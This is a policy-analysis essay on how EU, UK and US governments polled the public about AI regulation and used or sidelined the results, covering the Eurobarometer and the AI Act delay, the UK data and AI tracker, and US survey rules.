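The survey results could have informed the Commission's policy before they were published. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work* reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible for employment, promised on 23 January 2025 to push for new legislation on AI in the workplace. Her department had commissioned the survey and had probably had the results for months, but the public did not see them until three weeks after her promise. In the press release she was more guarded. She said that "we have a strong basis of rules" and that the Commission would look at how they apply, and she did not mention a new law.

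In December 2025, about a year and a half after the survey's fieldwork, the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover algorithmic management. The survey came in time for that decision. The table of eight uses could help officials decide where to be strict, and another result could help with the duty to inform staff: 49 per cent of people in work said their employer had told them about the use of digital technologies to manage activities, but only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation.

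The Commission had by then also studied how workers actually use AI. Its *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), published that October, presents a Joint Research Centre study which found that 30 per cent of workers use AI tools, that their experience is largely positive, and that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. A survey of workers' experience is a better guide to which practices cause harm than a survey of the general public's attitudes. Neither shows how much workers or employers would give up to have those practices restricted, which is what unions and employers disputed in the consultation.

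## The 2026 Digital Decade survey and the delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act classes as high-risk several of the workplace uses that Europeans disliked in the 2024 survey, such as software that selects job applicants or monitors staff. Companies must therefore meet a list of safety duties before selling such systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties. About three months later its pollsters began asking people across the Union whether AI should be carefully regulated or left as free as possible, and 80 per cent chose careful regulation, a result at odds with the proposed delay.

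### What the amendments postponed

The Act bans a few uses of AI, for example scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring, marking exams, checking credit and controlling borders. The duties include testing, cybersecurity and registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

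For stand-alone systems like these, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were worried about the date because too few technical standards and guidelines were ready, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Standards turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements a company can check, such as how to test a hiring tool for errors. Without them, a company can't be sure it has complied.

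The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is an EU law that amends several others at once). The final version delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, were delayed by a year to August 2028. Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, still took effect in August 2026 largely unchanged, as the law firm Morais Leitão (2026) noted.

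### The law and the survey side by side

The survey is part of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. The Commission reports on progress every year and publishes a Special Eurobarometer with the report. The European Commission's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) records that DG CNECT, the department in charge of digital policy and the AI Act, requested the 2025 edition. Interviews for that edition took place in February and March 2025. Telefónica's blog post *Eurobarometer 2025* (2025) reports that more than nine in ten people wanted urgent action to protect children online, and 89 per cent saw a need for more research into secure digital technology. In the same post, the telecoms company asked for rules that favour investment. The 2026 edition followed the same calendar.

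| Date | The law | The survey |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amendments | – |
| February to March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions | Fieldwork |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a deal on 7 May | The Commission releases first figures, led by child protection |
| 2 June 2026 | Parliament's committees approve the deal, by 93 votes to 4 with 15 abstentions | – |
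| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions | – |
| 17 June 2026 | – | The Commission publishes the full survey with its annual report |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law | – |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for stand-alone high-risk systems | – |

The Commission proposed the delay before the interviews began, so the survey could not have informed the proposal. It could still have informed the negotiations between Parliament and the Council, because the Commission takes part in them and can amend or withdraw its proposal along the way. Fieldwork ended more than five weeks before the negotiators reached their deal, but the first figures came out in May, so the public had a few days at most to see them before the deal.

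The full results appeared the day after Parliament's final vote, but the timing was probably not in bad faith. The previous year's report had come out on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital decade* (2025), so mid-June was the normal date, and the figure on AI regulation had been public since May. Parliament and the Council also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the poll. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reported that they wanted the amendments in place before 2 August, when the old duties would otherwise have started to apply.

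### A choice between two costs

*Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reproduces the two positions that interviewers offered respondents. The first was that AI should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, and the second was that its development should be allowed with "as few restrictions as possible", even if this brings some safety risks. Across the EU, 80 per cent chose the first, 15 per cent the second and 5 per cent neither. In Belgium, 80 per cent chose the first and 18 per cent the second.

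This forced choice is a better design than the agree-or-disagree items of 2024, because respondents' tendency to agree with statements cannot inflate both answers at once, and because choosing either regulation or freedom meant giving up the other.

The same survey shows how people answer when a question mentions no trade-off. In it, 66 per cent of Belgians said the EU should work with member states to speed up the development and take-up of AI. Since 80 per cent also wanted careful regulation, at least 46 per cent held both views. A minister could quote the first figure to support loosening the rules or the second to support keeping them.

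However, the forced choice sets safety risks, which fall on everyone, against constraints on AI developers, which fall on companies that few respondents work for. The question does not mention higher prices, later access to a useful product or lost jobs. Support was lower when the survey did mention a higher price. While 85 per cent wanted investment in digital services developed and controlled in Europe, only 58 per cent would switch to an EU provider at a slightly higher cost. These are different questions, and switching provider is a nuisance at any price, but the drop suggests that mentioning a drawback for respondents themselves might have reduced the 80 per cent too.

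The options also leave out any middle position. Someone who wants a few light rules has to choose between "carefully regulated" and "as few restrictions as possible", and would probably pick the first. The 80 per cent may therefore include both people who think the AI Act goes too far and people who think it is too weak.

The question also cannot measure views on a delay. Two people who want careful regulation could give the same answer even if one thinks it careless to impose duties before technical standards exist and the other sees every month without regulation as a risk. To separate them, a question would have to offer a choice such as "start on time, even if some companies cannot yet tell how to comply" or "wait for the standards, even if risky systems go unchecked for longer". The Commission had proposed the delay before fieldwork, so it could have asked about it, but it reported no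 result on the subject in either of its two releases.

### How other polls compare

In late 2025, as part of launching its own monthly survey, YouGov put a similar choice to people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. In each country, 55 to 73 per cent thought it more important that governments regulate AI effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI", while 11 to 20 per cent preferred free development with less regulation. YouGov had no policy to defend, so its results are some evidence that the Commission's 80 per cent does not come from a slanted questionnaire.

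Support was lower in the YouGov poll, but this may be mainly because more people did not choose, at least 7 per cent in every country. Without the undecided, 84 per cent of Eurobarometer respondents picked regulation (80 ÷ 95). YouGov's published ranges put the equivalent share in each of its countries between 73 per cent (55 ÷ 75) and 87 per cent (73 ÷ 84). The two polls' results could therefore match quite closely among people who expressed a view, so the lower support does not necessarily mean that slower development put more people off than constraints on developers did.

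People can also want rules for AI without disliking it. Majorities in both Spain and France supported regulation, although half of the Spanish respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 44 per cent of the French expected a negative one. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that 41 to 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. Bourdieu would have suspected that a forced choice creates opinions that such people did not have. That may be true of some, but people can reasonably want safety rules for a technology before deciding whether they like it.

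A single-choice question also hides how much people's answers depend on the situation they imagine. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. But demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest in scenarios where jobs disappeared without any extra profit for firms, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared as well. The Eurobarometer question described no scenario, so its 80 per cent is an average over whatever situations respondents had in mind.

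### Which results the Commission promoted

The European Commission released the survey in stages. In May it announced the first figures in its *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). On 17 June it published a press release, its annual report, *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), and a web page for the whole set, *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026). Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation, reproduces the press release in full.

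| Document | Results it led with | Treatment of the 80% for careful regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First figures, May | 92% want stronger protection for children online | Introduced as part of "a key message", with the constraints on developers |
| Press release, 17 June | 79% call digital policy a top priority; 85% want investment in European infrastructure; 82% want less dependence on foreign technology | After figures on the use of generative AI, with the constraints but without the word "safety" |
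| Annual report | A box with the same figures, and those on children and online manipulation | Absent from the box; one clause just before it, where rules "slow down" developers |
| Web page | 79%, 85% and 82%, as public support for "Europe's digital ambitions" | Under "societal challenges", with no cost attached |

The Commission did not hide the awkward result, although it had tried to hide one on Israel in 2003. It gave the result most prominence in May, when it wrote that Europeans were "increasingly demanding safeguards". It gave no earlier figure for the AI question to support the claim of an increase. The increases it did report were in concern about fake news and about the protection of minors, each up eight points since 2024.

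By June the main theme was technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to make and control its own technology. On 3 June the Commission had adopted a package of proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI, and the survey now showed support for the idea behind it. In the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026), the responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the recent measures "a pivotal moment". Fieldwork ended two months before the package was adopted, so the survey could have informed it. But interviewers asked about independence in general, and the press release overstated one answer, describing people willing to switch provider at a "slightly" higher cost as willing to switch "even at a higher cost".

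In the annual report, the Commission wrote that "around four out of five" Europeans support EU-owned AI tools and believe in careful regulation, but support for EU-owned tools was 74 per cent. The Commission also combined two separate answers into one demand for more European AI. On the web page, it listed the AI omnibus among the measures of its sovereignty agenda, alongside the Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act. Readers who had just seen 85 per cent support for European infrastructure could easily conclude that the public also supports the amendments to the AI Act, although no reported question connects the two.

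This is an indirect form of legitimating use. The Commission cited strong support for a broad aim and listed the contested law under that aim, but placed the question closest to the law under another heading. In the same report, it called the Digital Omnibus, the wider package that includes the AI amendments, a "precondition" for getting companies to adopt digital technology faster.

In an annex to the report, the European Commission says it based its advice to member states on each country's performance on the targets, an assessment of its policies, its particular circumstances and its response to earlier recommendations. It does not list public opinion. The annex's introduction cites the survey for the finding that three in four Europeans say digital services make their lives easier. The Commission also mentions "relevant studies" as a source for its analysis, so the survey may have played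 some part, but evidently not a large one.

Much of the press followed the Commission's lead. Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe's digital agenda* reported the May figures, but presented as new some percentages that the Commission had quoted from the 2025 edition. Euronews' *Do EU citizens want the bloc to limit its reliance* (2026) led with dependence on foreign technology. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) did compare the 80 per cent with the 15 per cent, but described the smaller group as favouring development "without restrictions", which is more extreme than the option they had chosen.

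### A later start or weaker rules

The Brussels Times did note that the survey came out a day after Parliament voted to change the AI Act. On 19 June a Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that the omnibus "brings simpler, innovation-friendly rules for AI", sets "a clear implementation timeline" for high-risk systems, and protects citizens by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people. The spokesperson also pointed to the EU's laws on online platforms.

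This answer describes other kinds of protection instead of the one the question asked about. Campaigners welcomed the ban on nude deepfakes, but it doesn't help someone who wants hiring software tested before sale. "A clear timeline" is also a euphemism for a postponement. Parliament had given a better defence in March. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament wanted guidance and standards to be ready to help companies comply.

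On that defence, the amendments keep regulation and change only its timetable. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* likewise describes the changes as preserving the Act's structure and core safeguards. This view has considerable merit. The duties still exist and now have fixed dates, and even with the delay, the EU remains much closer to careful regulation than to "as few restrictions as possible". Only 57 members of Parliament voted against the final text, although abstentions rose from 23 in March to 174 in June. The share of people who think the EU protects their digital rights well also rose, from 44 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, though most of them had probably never heard of the omnibus.

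The amendments also changed which products the high-risk rules cover. Makers of machinery now have to follow only their own sector's safety law, which must ensure an equivalent level of protection. A narrower definition of "safety component" means that products whose AI merely assists users or improves performance no longer face high-risk duties automatically. Some products will therefore avoid the duties even in 2028. The delay can also have permanent effects, because the original Act exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, products put on sale during the extra 16 months will also qualify for the exemption. Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech accused the EU of tearing up the "legal foundations" of its digital sovereignty. That overstates the change, since most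 of the duties remain, but the amendments do move in the direction that 15 per cent of respondents preferred.

The Commission justified the delay by saying that rules should be friendlier to innovation, but only a minority of respondents preferred this when the alternative was safety. The survey does not show that most Europeans opposed the delay, and a campaigner who claimed so would be repeating the mistake that unions made with the survey on AI at work. The Commission did not change course, and it explained why only after a journalist asked.

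### Nineteen days for a poll on child safety

Two days after publishing the Digital Decade survey, the Commission started interviewing for another, Flash Eurobarometer 584. From 19 to 24 June 2026 its pollsters questioned 25,904 people online in all 27 member states, according to AgenSIR's *Eurobarometer* (2026). The results came out on 13 July. The European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer* (2026) opens with the dangers children face on social media. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent were worried about cyberbullying and 70 per cent about grooming and sexual exploitation. Questions on democracy, defence and clean energy come later.

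The poll came out on the same day as the report of an expert panel that Commission President von der Leyen had set up to advise on children's safety online. The panel had met three times between March and June, and the European Commission (2026) intended to make proposals based on the report after the summer. The poll came too late to affect the panel's meetings but early enough to affect the proposals, and it was well timed to show that people wanted action.

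An online survey with one short questionnaire is quicker to process than the Eurobarometer's usual long interviews, which partly explains the difference in speed. The full Digital Decade results took at least 11 weeks, and the AI-at-work survey nearly nine months. But the Commission released a few Digital Decade figures in May, before the full report was ready and within about three months of the earliest interviews. It could probably have done the same with the results on AI at work in the summer of 2024, or released the 80 per cent figure in April, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating.

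## The United Kingdom: the tracker of public attitudes to data and AI

British officials began tracking public opinion on AI in December 2021, more than two years before the European Commission ordered its survey on AI at work. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI, designed the tracker, a survey that repeats its questions to measure change. The unit later came under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit published four waves of results, but none of the tracker's headline questions was about whether AI needed a law. In a different DSIT survey, which began in November 2025, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that government legislation was necessary to make AI safer.

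### Four waves of interviews

The polling firm Savanta did the interviewing for every wave.

| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online sample | Telephone sample | Published | Foreword by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 November to 20 December 2021 | 4,250 | 200 | March 2022 | None |
| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 | 2 November 2022 | Chair of CDEI's advisory board |
| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | 209 | Current version dated 12 February 2024 | Minister for AI |
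| 4 | July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 | 16 December 2024 | Minister for AI |

Online surveys miss people who rarely go online, so Savanta also telephoned about 200 of them in each wave. In the later waves, people qualified if at least three of five statements, such as "I don't tend to use email", described them. The telephone group in the first report, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), had an average age of 71 and was entirely white. CDEI began weighting this group's answers only in the second wave, so the trend for the group starts in 2022.

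In 2024, 51 per cent of these people thought AI would affect them badly, against 29 per cent of the online sample, according to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). The 51 per cent figure is based on only 77 people, which would mean a margin of error of about 11 points even in a random sample. The unit reported the two samples separately, so its national figures leave this group out. If one adult in twenty belonged to the group, including them would raise the national share expecting a bad effect only from 29 to about 30 per cent.

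### What the questions measured

Respondents rated AI's likely effect on society from 0 to 10 and typed the one word that best described how they felt about it. They also said whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about data, a format that encourages people to agree regardless of what the statement says. They chose up to three items from lists of risks or sectors, which shows what people rank highest but not how strongly they feel. Each wave also included a conjoint experiment on sharing data or using AI.

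| Online sample | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain it at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Expected AI to be good for healthcare | – | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Expected AI to harm job opportunities for people like them | – | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| Gave "scary" as their one word | – | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Trusted the government to act in their interest | 40% | 33% | 31% | 38% |

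Most of the change came between the second and third waves, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who expected AI to help their job prospects fell from 33 to 22 per cent over that period. Opinion on jobs and healthcare changed little after that, although the share using chatbots monthly in their private lives rose from 34 to 40 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

The shares for "scary" are mentions divided by valid answers. They rose in both intervals, but mentions of "good" also rose, from 53 in 2023 to 116 in 2024, while mentions of "unsure" fell from 209 to 159. Some undecided people may have been forming opinions, both positive and negative. The rise in trust in the government in 2024 probably has little to do with data or AI, because interviewing began in the same month as a general election that brought Labour to power, so people were being asked about a different government from the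 year before.

### How a score of 6 became positive

The tracker's most quotable trend, in views of AI's effect on society, is not comparable before and after 2024 because DSIT changed how it grouped the scores. In the two previous waves, CDEI had counted scores of 8 to 10 as positive, 0 to 3 as negative and those in between as neutral. On that basis, CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022) reported that 16 per cent were positive and 21 per cent negative. In 2023 the figures were 14 and 25 per cent. For the fourth wave, DSIT counted 6 to 10 as positive and 0 to 4 as negative, and reported that 43 per cent were positive and 33 per cent negative.

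Anyone comparing the two reports without reading the footnotes would think that optimism had tripled in a year and overtaken pessimism. DSIT disclosed the change in a footnote, which describes the categories as "slightly adjusted". The new categories are fairer, because the old ones counted four scores as negative and only three as positive. But the text of the report does not give the 2024 result on the old categories or the 2023 result on the new ones. Either would have shown whether the growth in pessimism that CDEI reported a year earlier had continued. Nothing indicates that anyone changed the categories to improve the result, but a minister would have found the new figures much easier to quote.

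The same report's summary states that "public perceptions are dominated by concerns", which is too gloomy. This conclusion is based mainly on the one-word question. The four most common answers were "scary", "worried", "unsure" and "concerned", but the three negative words made up 884 of 3,225 valid answers, or about 27 per cent. Someone who finds AI scary can still expect society to gain from it.

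DSIT's 2024 report also left out a result that the department had featured before. In 2023, respondents chose the greatest risks of AI from a list, and 34 per cent picked humans losing control of it, almost as many as picked the loss of human creativity. DSIT asked the question again in 2024, with new options on personal data and energy use, but the report gives none of the shares and instead describes what people were posting about AI's risks on the social network X.

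### What ministers wrote above the results

The first report had no foreword, and CDEI wrote in it, "We do not seek to make recommendations". Edwina Dunn, who chaired CDEI's advisory board, introduced the second report. She acknowledged public concerns about data and warned that low trust "acts as a barrier to data-driven innovation". Her account matched the findings, but it also gave the survey the purpose of helping the government remove that barrier.

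From the third wave on, ministers wrote the forewords. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI, began CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* with AI's "huge potential for public good". The summary that followed reported that "the public is becoming more pessimistic about its impact on society". For the fourth wave, Labour's Feryal Clark wrote of "unparalleled potential to drive transformative change". She linked the survey to economic growth and called the government's new Data Bill "a pivotal step". The finding that concerns dominated public perceptions came a few paragraphs later.

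Neither minister cited any figures on what people think of AI, and they mentioned concerns only as something for the government to understand or address. But unlike the Commission's press release on AI at work, they did not alter what respondents had said, and the reports published under their names stated the unwelcome findings plainly. Trendall's news article *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024) led with the gloomy conclusion rather than the minister's message.

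The forewords also explain why the tracker left out questions about whether the government should stop expanding the use of data and AI, or legislate first. If the government has already decided on that expansion and sees distrust as the main difficulty, it has more need to know what would make people more comfortable.

### Where the tracker could have shaped policy

Camrose wrote that the findings would "continue to underpin" the government's approach, and Clark wrote that they would continue to shape it. Neither named a decision the findings had changed. The first two tests set out at the start, on the timing of fieldwork and the options open to respondents, are the easiest to apply.

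The Conservative government's white paper on AI regulation, published in March 2023, put off any new law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles. CDEI had published two waves of the tracker by then, early enough to inform this choice. But the most relevant question asked people to pick up to three areas that governments should "carefully manage" so that AI did not lead to bad outcomes. Policing and healthcare came first in 2022, with 31 per cent each. This ranking could help ministers decide which regulators needed attention first, but it did not measure whether people wanted a law. On the white paper's central choice, the tracker could therefore only have lent apparent support to a position that ministers had reached on other grounds.

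The unit's later reports drew conclusions that this question could not support. They described the answers as views on regulation, although respondents had heard only "carefully manage". The share choosing healthcare, the police or social care fell after 2022, and DSIT suggested that public confidence in the governance of AI might be growing in those areas. But respondents could pick only three areas, so a rise in one pushed another down, and the 2024 list included a new option, the tax system. Someone who wanted stricter control everywhere would still have had to leave out most of the list.

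The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government, appeared on 13 January 2025, four weeks after the fourth wave. The government had commissioned it in July 2024, while Savanta was interviewing. Much of the plan concerns computing capacity, access to data and the adoption of AI in public services. Respondents could not say in the survey how much public money should go on computing, but 40 per cent expected AI to improve the quality of public services. That figure would support the plan but not test it, because it is compatible with either a fast or a slow rollout.

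#### The National Data Library

The tracker had a better chance of influencing the National Data Library, a project to make public-sector data easier to share and use. The fourth wave came too late to affect the decision to build the library, which Labour had promised in its June 2024 manifesto, but the government had not yet decided who should have access and on what conditions.

In 2023 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures, recommended that the government maintain the tracker and extend it to cover data linking. The fourth wave included a conjoint experiment in response to that advice, and this origin is a point in the experiment's favour. Respondents saw six pairs of scenarios in which one organisation shared personal data with another, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Half the sample had to assume that the data was anonymous, and the other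 half that it identified people.

Which organisations were involved mattered most. When the data was anonymous, people chose 75.5 per cent of the scenarios in which the National Health Service (NHS) received it and 29.3 per cent of those in which a big technology company did. The shares for different safeguards ranged only from 47.5 to 53.1 per cent. DSIT concluded in its summary that people place less importance on safeguards than on the organisations involved.

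That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Every scenario included one of five real protections, such as full transparency about who has access, or limits on how long researchers may use the data. The experiment therefore shows that people did not much mind which protection they got, but it did not test whether they would accept having none. In the first wave, CDEI had compared "strict", "some" and "no" rules, and people were much less willing to share data when there were no rules. An official planning the library from the 2024 summary alone could conclude that a trusted name matters more than a strict rule, although nobody had tested that.

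Respondents also had no option to refuse all data sharing. DSIT acknowledges this and advises readers to treat some choices as the "least bad" option. The result can guide the design of a data library, but it can't show that people want one. Respondents' aversion to technology companies is awkward for ministers. Barring those companies from the data, or explaining publicly why they should have it, would suggest that the poll had influenced policy.

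#### AI in public services

In the third wave, CDEI used a similar experiment to compare uses of AI. The AI's purpose explained more than 60 per cent of people's choices, its risks about 24 per cent and its benefits 13 to 15 per cent. People favoured using AI to detect cancer in X-rays and to find households that needed help with energy bills. They were averse to using it to mark homework or to assess whether someone would repay a loan.

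In August 2024 the government announced a £4 million project to help develop AI tools for teachers, including tools for marking. This is the closest any British policy on record came to going against the tracker, though the conflict is mild. The experiment measured preferences between uses, so marking homework could rank below cancer detection even if most people did not oppose it, and a tool that helps teachers mark is different from one that replaces them. The fourth wave's experiment covered data sharing, so it did not test homework marking again.

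The best case for informing use is less conspicuous than these. To check whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly, an organisation needs to know the ethnicity of the people it affects. In 2022 CDEI asked people whether they would rather provide such information so that someone could check the system for unfairness, or withhold it even if that meant nobody could. Sixty-nine per cent would share their ethnicity, 68 per cent their gender and 61 per cent their region. CDEI said the findings would inform its work on helping organisations obtain such data. It had a practical decision to make and asked a question whose answer could have gone against it. The only evidence that it used the answer is its own statement of intent in the same report.

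### A new survey instead of a fifth wave

DSIT does not appear to have published a fifth wave, although in December 2024 it described how it would rotate questions in future waves. In September 2025 it published the privacy notice for a different project, the DSIT Public Engagement Survey, which covers internet access, digital skills, science and AI.

Verian, which also does the interviewing for the Eurobarometer, runs the tracker. The firm drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four people aged 16 or over at each to answer online. It sent paper questionnaires with a reminder to some addresses, mainly in the poorest areas and where it expected everyone to be over 65. The survey ran in three batches from 18 November 2025 to 31 March 2026. After Verian removed 1,477 doubtful responses, 30,698 remained, a little over a tenth of them on paper.

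This sample is much better than the tracker's, which Savanta recruited by filling quotas from an online supplier. The paper version also includes people who are offline in the national figures, so the survey doesn't need a separate telephone group. Its weak point is the 21 per cent response rate. That is somewhat higher than the rates critics attacked in the Eurobarometer, but people interested in technology may still have been more likely to reply.

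Because the method changed, the new survey's results cannot be used to continue the tracker's trend. One question kept almost the same wording. In the 2024 tracker, 44 per cent agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, and in the new survey 64 per cent did, according to DSIT (2026). Opinion may have improved, but a rise of 20 points in under two years more likely reflects the change of method, at least in part. Running both surveys once in the same months would have shown how much of the rise came from the new method.

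The AI questions also changed. The question on AI's effect on society now concerns its current effect rather than its future effect, and the scale runs from 1 to 10, so it has no midpoint. The largest group, 20 per cent, chose 5, which many people probably take to be neutral although it is in the lower half of the scale. The highest score was chosen by 2 per cent and the lowest by 8 per cent.

Most of the other results cover people's use of AI and their worries about it. Fifty-nine per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months, ranging from at least three-quarters of adults under 45 to 8 per cent of those aged 85 or over. Forty-seven per cent chose easier access to information as a benefit, and 11 per cent saw no benefits. Larger shares reported concerns, with 74 per cent worried that AI's information might be wrong, 69 per cent about privacy and security, and 63 per cent about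 lost jobs. Respondents could tick as many boxes as they liked, so a long list of plausible concerns will produce high figures, but only 3 per cent had no concerns.

### Who sets the release date

The government published the tracker on its website as "Research and analysis", according to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* page. The new survey has a different legal and professional standing because its results are official statistics, which the department must produce under the Code of Practice for Statistics.

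Under that code, a department's senior statistician, a civil servant, decides the content and timing of a release. DSIT generally announces the month of its regular statistics a year ahead and the exact date four weeks ahead, and publishes at 9:30 am. Ministers normally see the figures no more than 24 hours before everyone else. DSIT (2025) also told the people it was about to survey that it would publish the results every year as official statistics, and promised to place the data in a public archive.

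These rules made publication only slightly faster. The new survey appeared on 16 July 2026, about 15 weeks after interviewing ended, compared with about 17 weeks for the tracker's fourth wave. But a press office can no longer hold the figures for a summit or a strategy launch. The release also has no ministerial foreword and names the statistician responsible.

Angela Merkel read her government's polls every Friday, months before the public could, but a British minister has to wait almost as long as a journalist for this survey's results. That makes it harder to use the survey to prepare a decision in private, or to ignore an unwelcome figure until the decision has been made.

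Although the tracker has official status, DSIT still chooses its subjects and pays for the survey. It can also drop a question next year, as the Commission did with several in the Eurobarometer. Regular publication makes a dropped question easier to spot, since users would see the series stop.

### Asking whether AI needs a law

In a questionnaire sent to British households, Verian asked how far people agreed "that Government legislation for AI is needed" for four purposes. DSIT published the questionnaire in full.

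| Purpose of the legislation | Strongly agree | Tend to agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59% | 21% | 80% |
| Improve transparency about how developers build AI | 55% | 23% | 78% |
| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49% | 22% | 71% |
| Prevent AI from replacing jobs | 50% | 21% | 71% |

Respondents could at last ask for a law, including one the government would dislike. Legislation to stop AI from replacing jobs would obstruct much of the adoption that the Action Plan called for. It received as much support as legislation against bias, which is also a reason for caution. All four purposes sound desirable and the question mentions no drawbacks, so some respondents were probably endorsing the purpose and giving little thought to the law. The EU's Digital Decade survey, from roughly the same months, did mention a drawback, and 80 per cent still favoured careful regulation.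 That is some reason to think British support would survive a mention of drawbacks, though the countries and the wording differ.

DSIT opened the release with six key findings on AI, nearly all about awareness and use and none about legislation. The statistics on legislation come near the end of the chapter on AI, just before the finding that 88 per cent are concerned about harmful AI-generated content, which is also absent from the key findings. Statisticians write these summaries, so these omissions are weaker evidence of political selection than the headlines in Brussels. They may simply reflect the fact that the department designed the survey to measure engagement with technology.

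The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which lists its plans for the coming session of Parliament, that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers had introduced no such bill when Verian sent out its first letters 16 months later. The Data Bill that Clark praised had become law in June 2025, but it deals mainly with access to data and does not regulate those developers. The new survey was therefore in time to inform a decision on AI legislation. However, it included no question about who the law should cover. The government's promise also covered only a handful of developers, so it was much narrower than a law to reduce bias or protect jobs.

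Researchers outside government had asked about laws earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed the British public with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), published that March, found that 72 per cent of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The department published its own figure almost 16 months later.

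The institutes' sample is strong because they selected people at random in both waves (Modhvadia, *How do people feel about AI?*). They also asked separately about the benefits and concerns of specific uses of AI, so a person could see both in facial recognition, for example, where a single scale from negative to positive would force them to average the two. But their question on laws, like the tracker, treats regulation as a way of making people comfortable with AI, so it fits badly for someone who wants a law because she does not want to be comfortable with a particular use. The 72 and 80 per cent figures measure different things, and neither question mentioned a drawback.

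A department has a reason to collect such figures even when others already have, because it needs its own poll if it wants to dispute a campaigner's. The energy department, DESNZ, inherited a tracker that dates from 2012 and is unusually frank about its purposes, which include evaluation, communication and the ability to "respond effectively to research published by external stakeholders". DSIT's survey would not help it dispute the institutes' figure on AI legislation, because DSIT's own figure is higher.

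## The United States: private White House polls and few official questions about AI

The American federal government mostly asks firms whether they use AI, while British officials now ask households whether AI needs a law. Every two weeks the Census Bureau, the main federal statistics agency, surveys part of a panel of about 1.2 million businesses. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". That month 3.7 per cent said they had, and by August 2025 the share was nearly 10 per cent. The answers help economists track how fast AI is spreading, but they can't show whether the firms' owners or workers want rules for it.

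Federal bodies collect opinions on other subjects. The National Science Foundation has long published indicators of public attitudes to science, and it pays for science questions in a large university-run survey. But the federal government has no equivalent of the Eurobarometer or Britain's new household survey. Americans learn about public opinion on AI policy from news organisations, universities and campaign groups. Presidents also have private polls, which their parties pay for.

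### What the law lets an agency ask

American law allows official polls on AI but slows them down. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed to limit the number of forms the government makes people fill in, also applies to opinion polls. Its definitions, printed in the Federal Register, cover any "facts or opinions" that an agency obtains by asking ten or more people identical questions. The U.S. Code counts the Executive Office of the President as an agency, so White House officials cannot avoid the Act by ordering an official poll themselves.

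An agency must normally take public comments on its plan for 60 days and then for another 30, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains. Most agencies expect the whole process to take six to nine months, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act* on the government's website for digital services.

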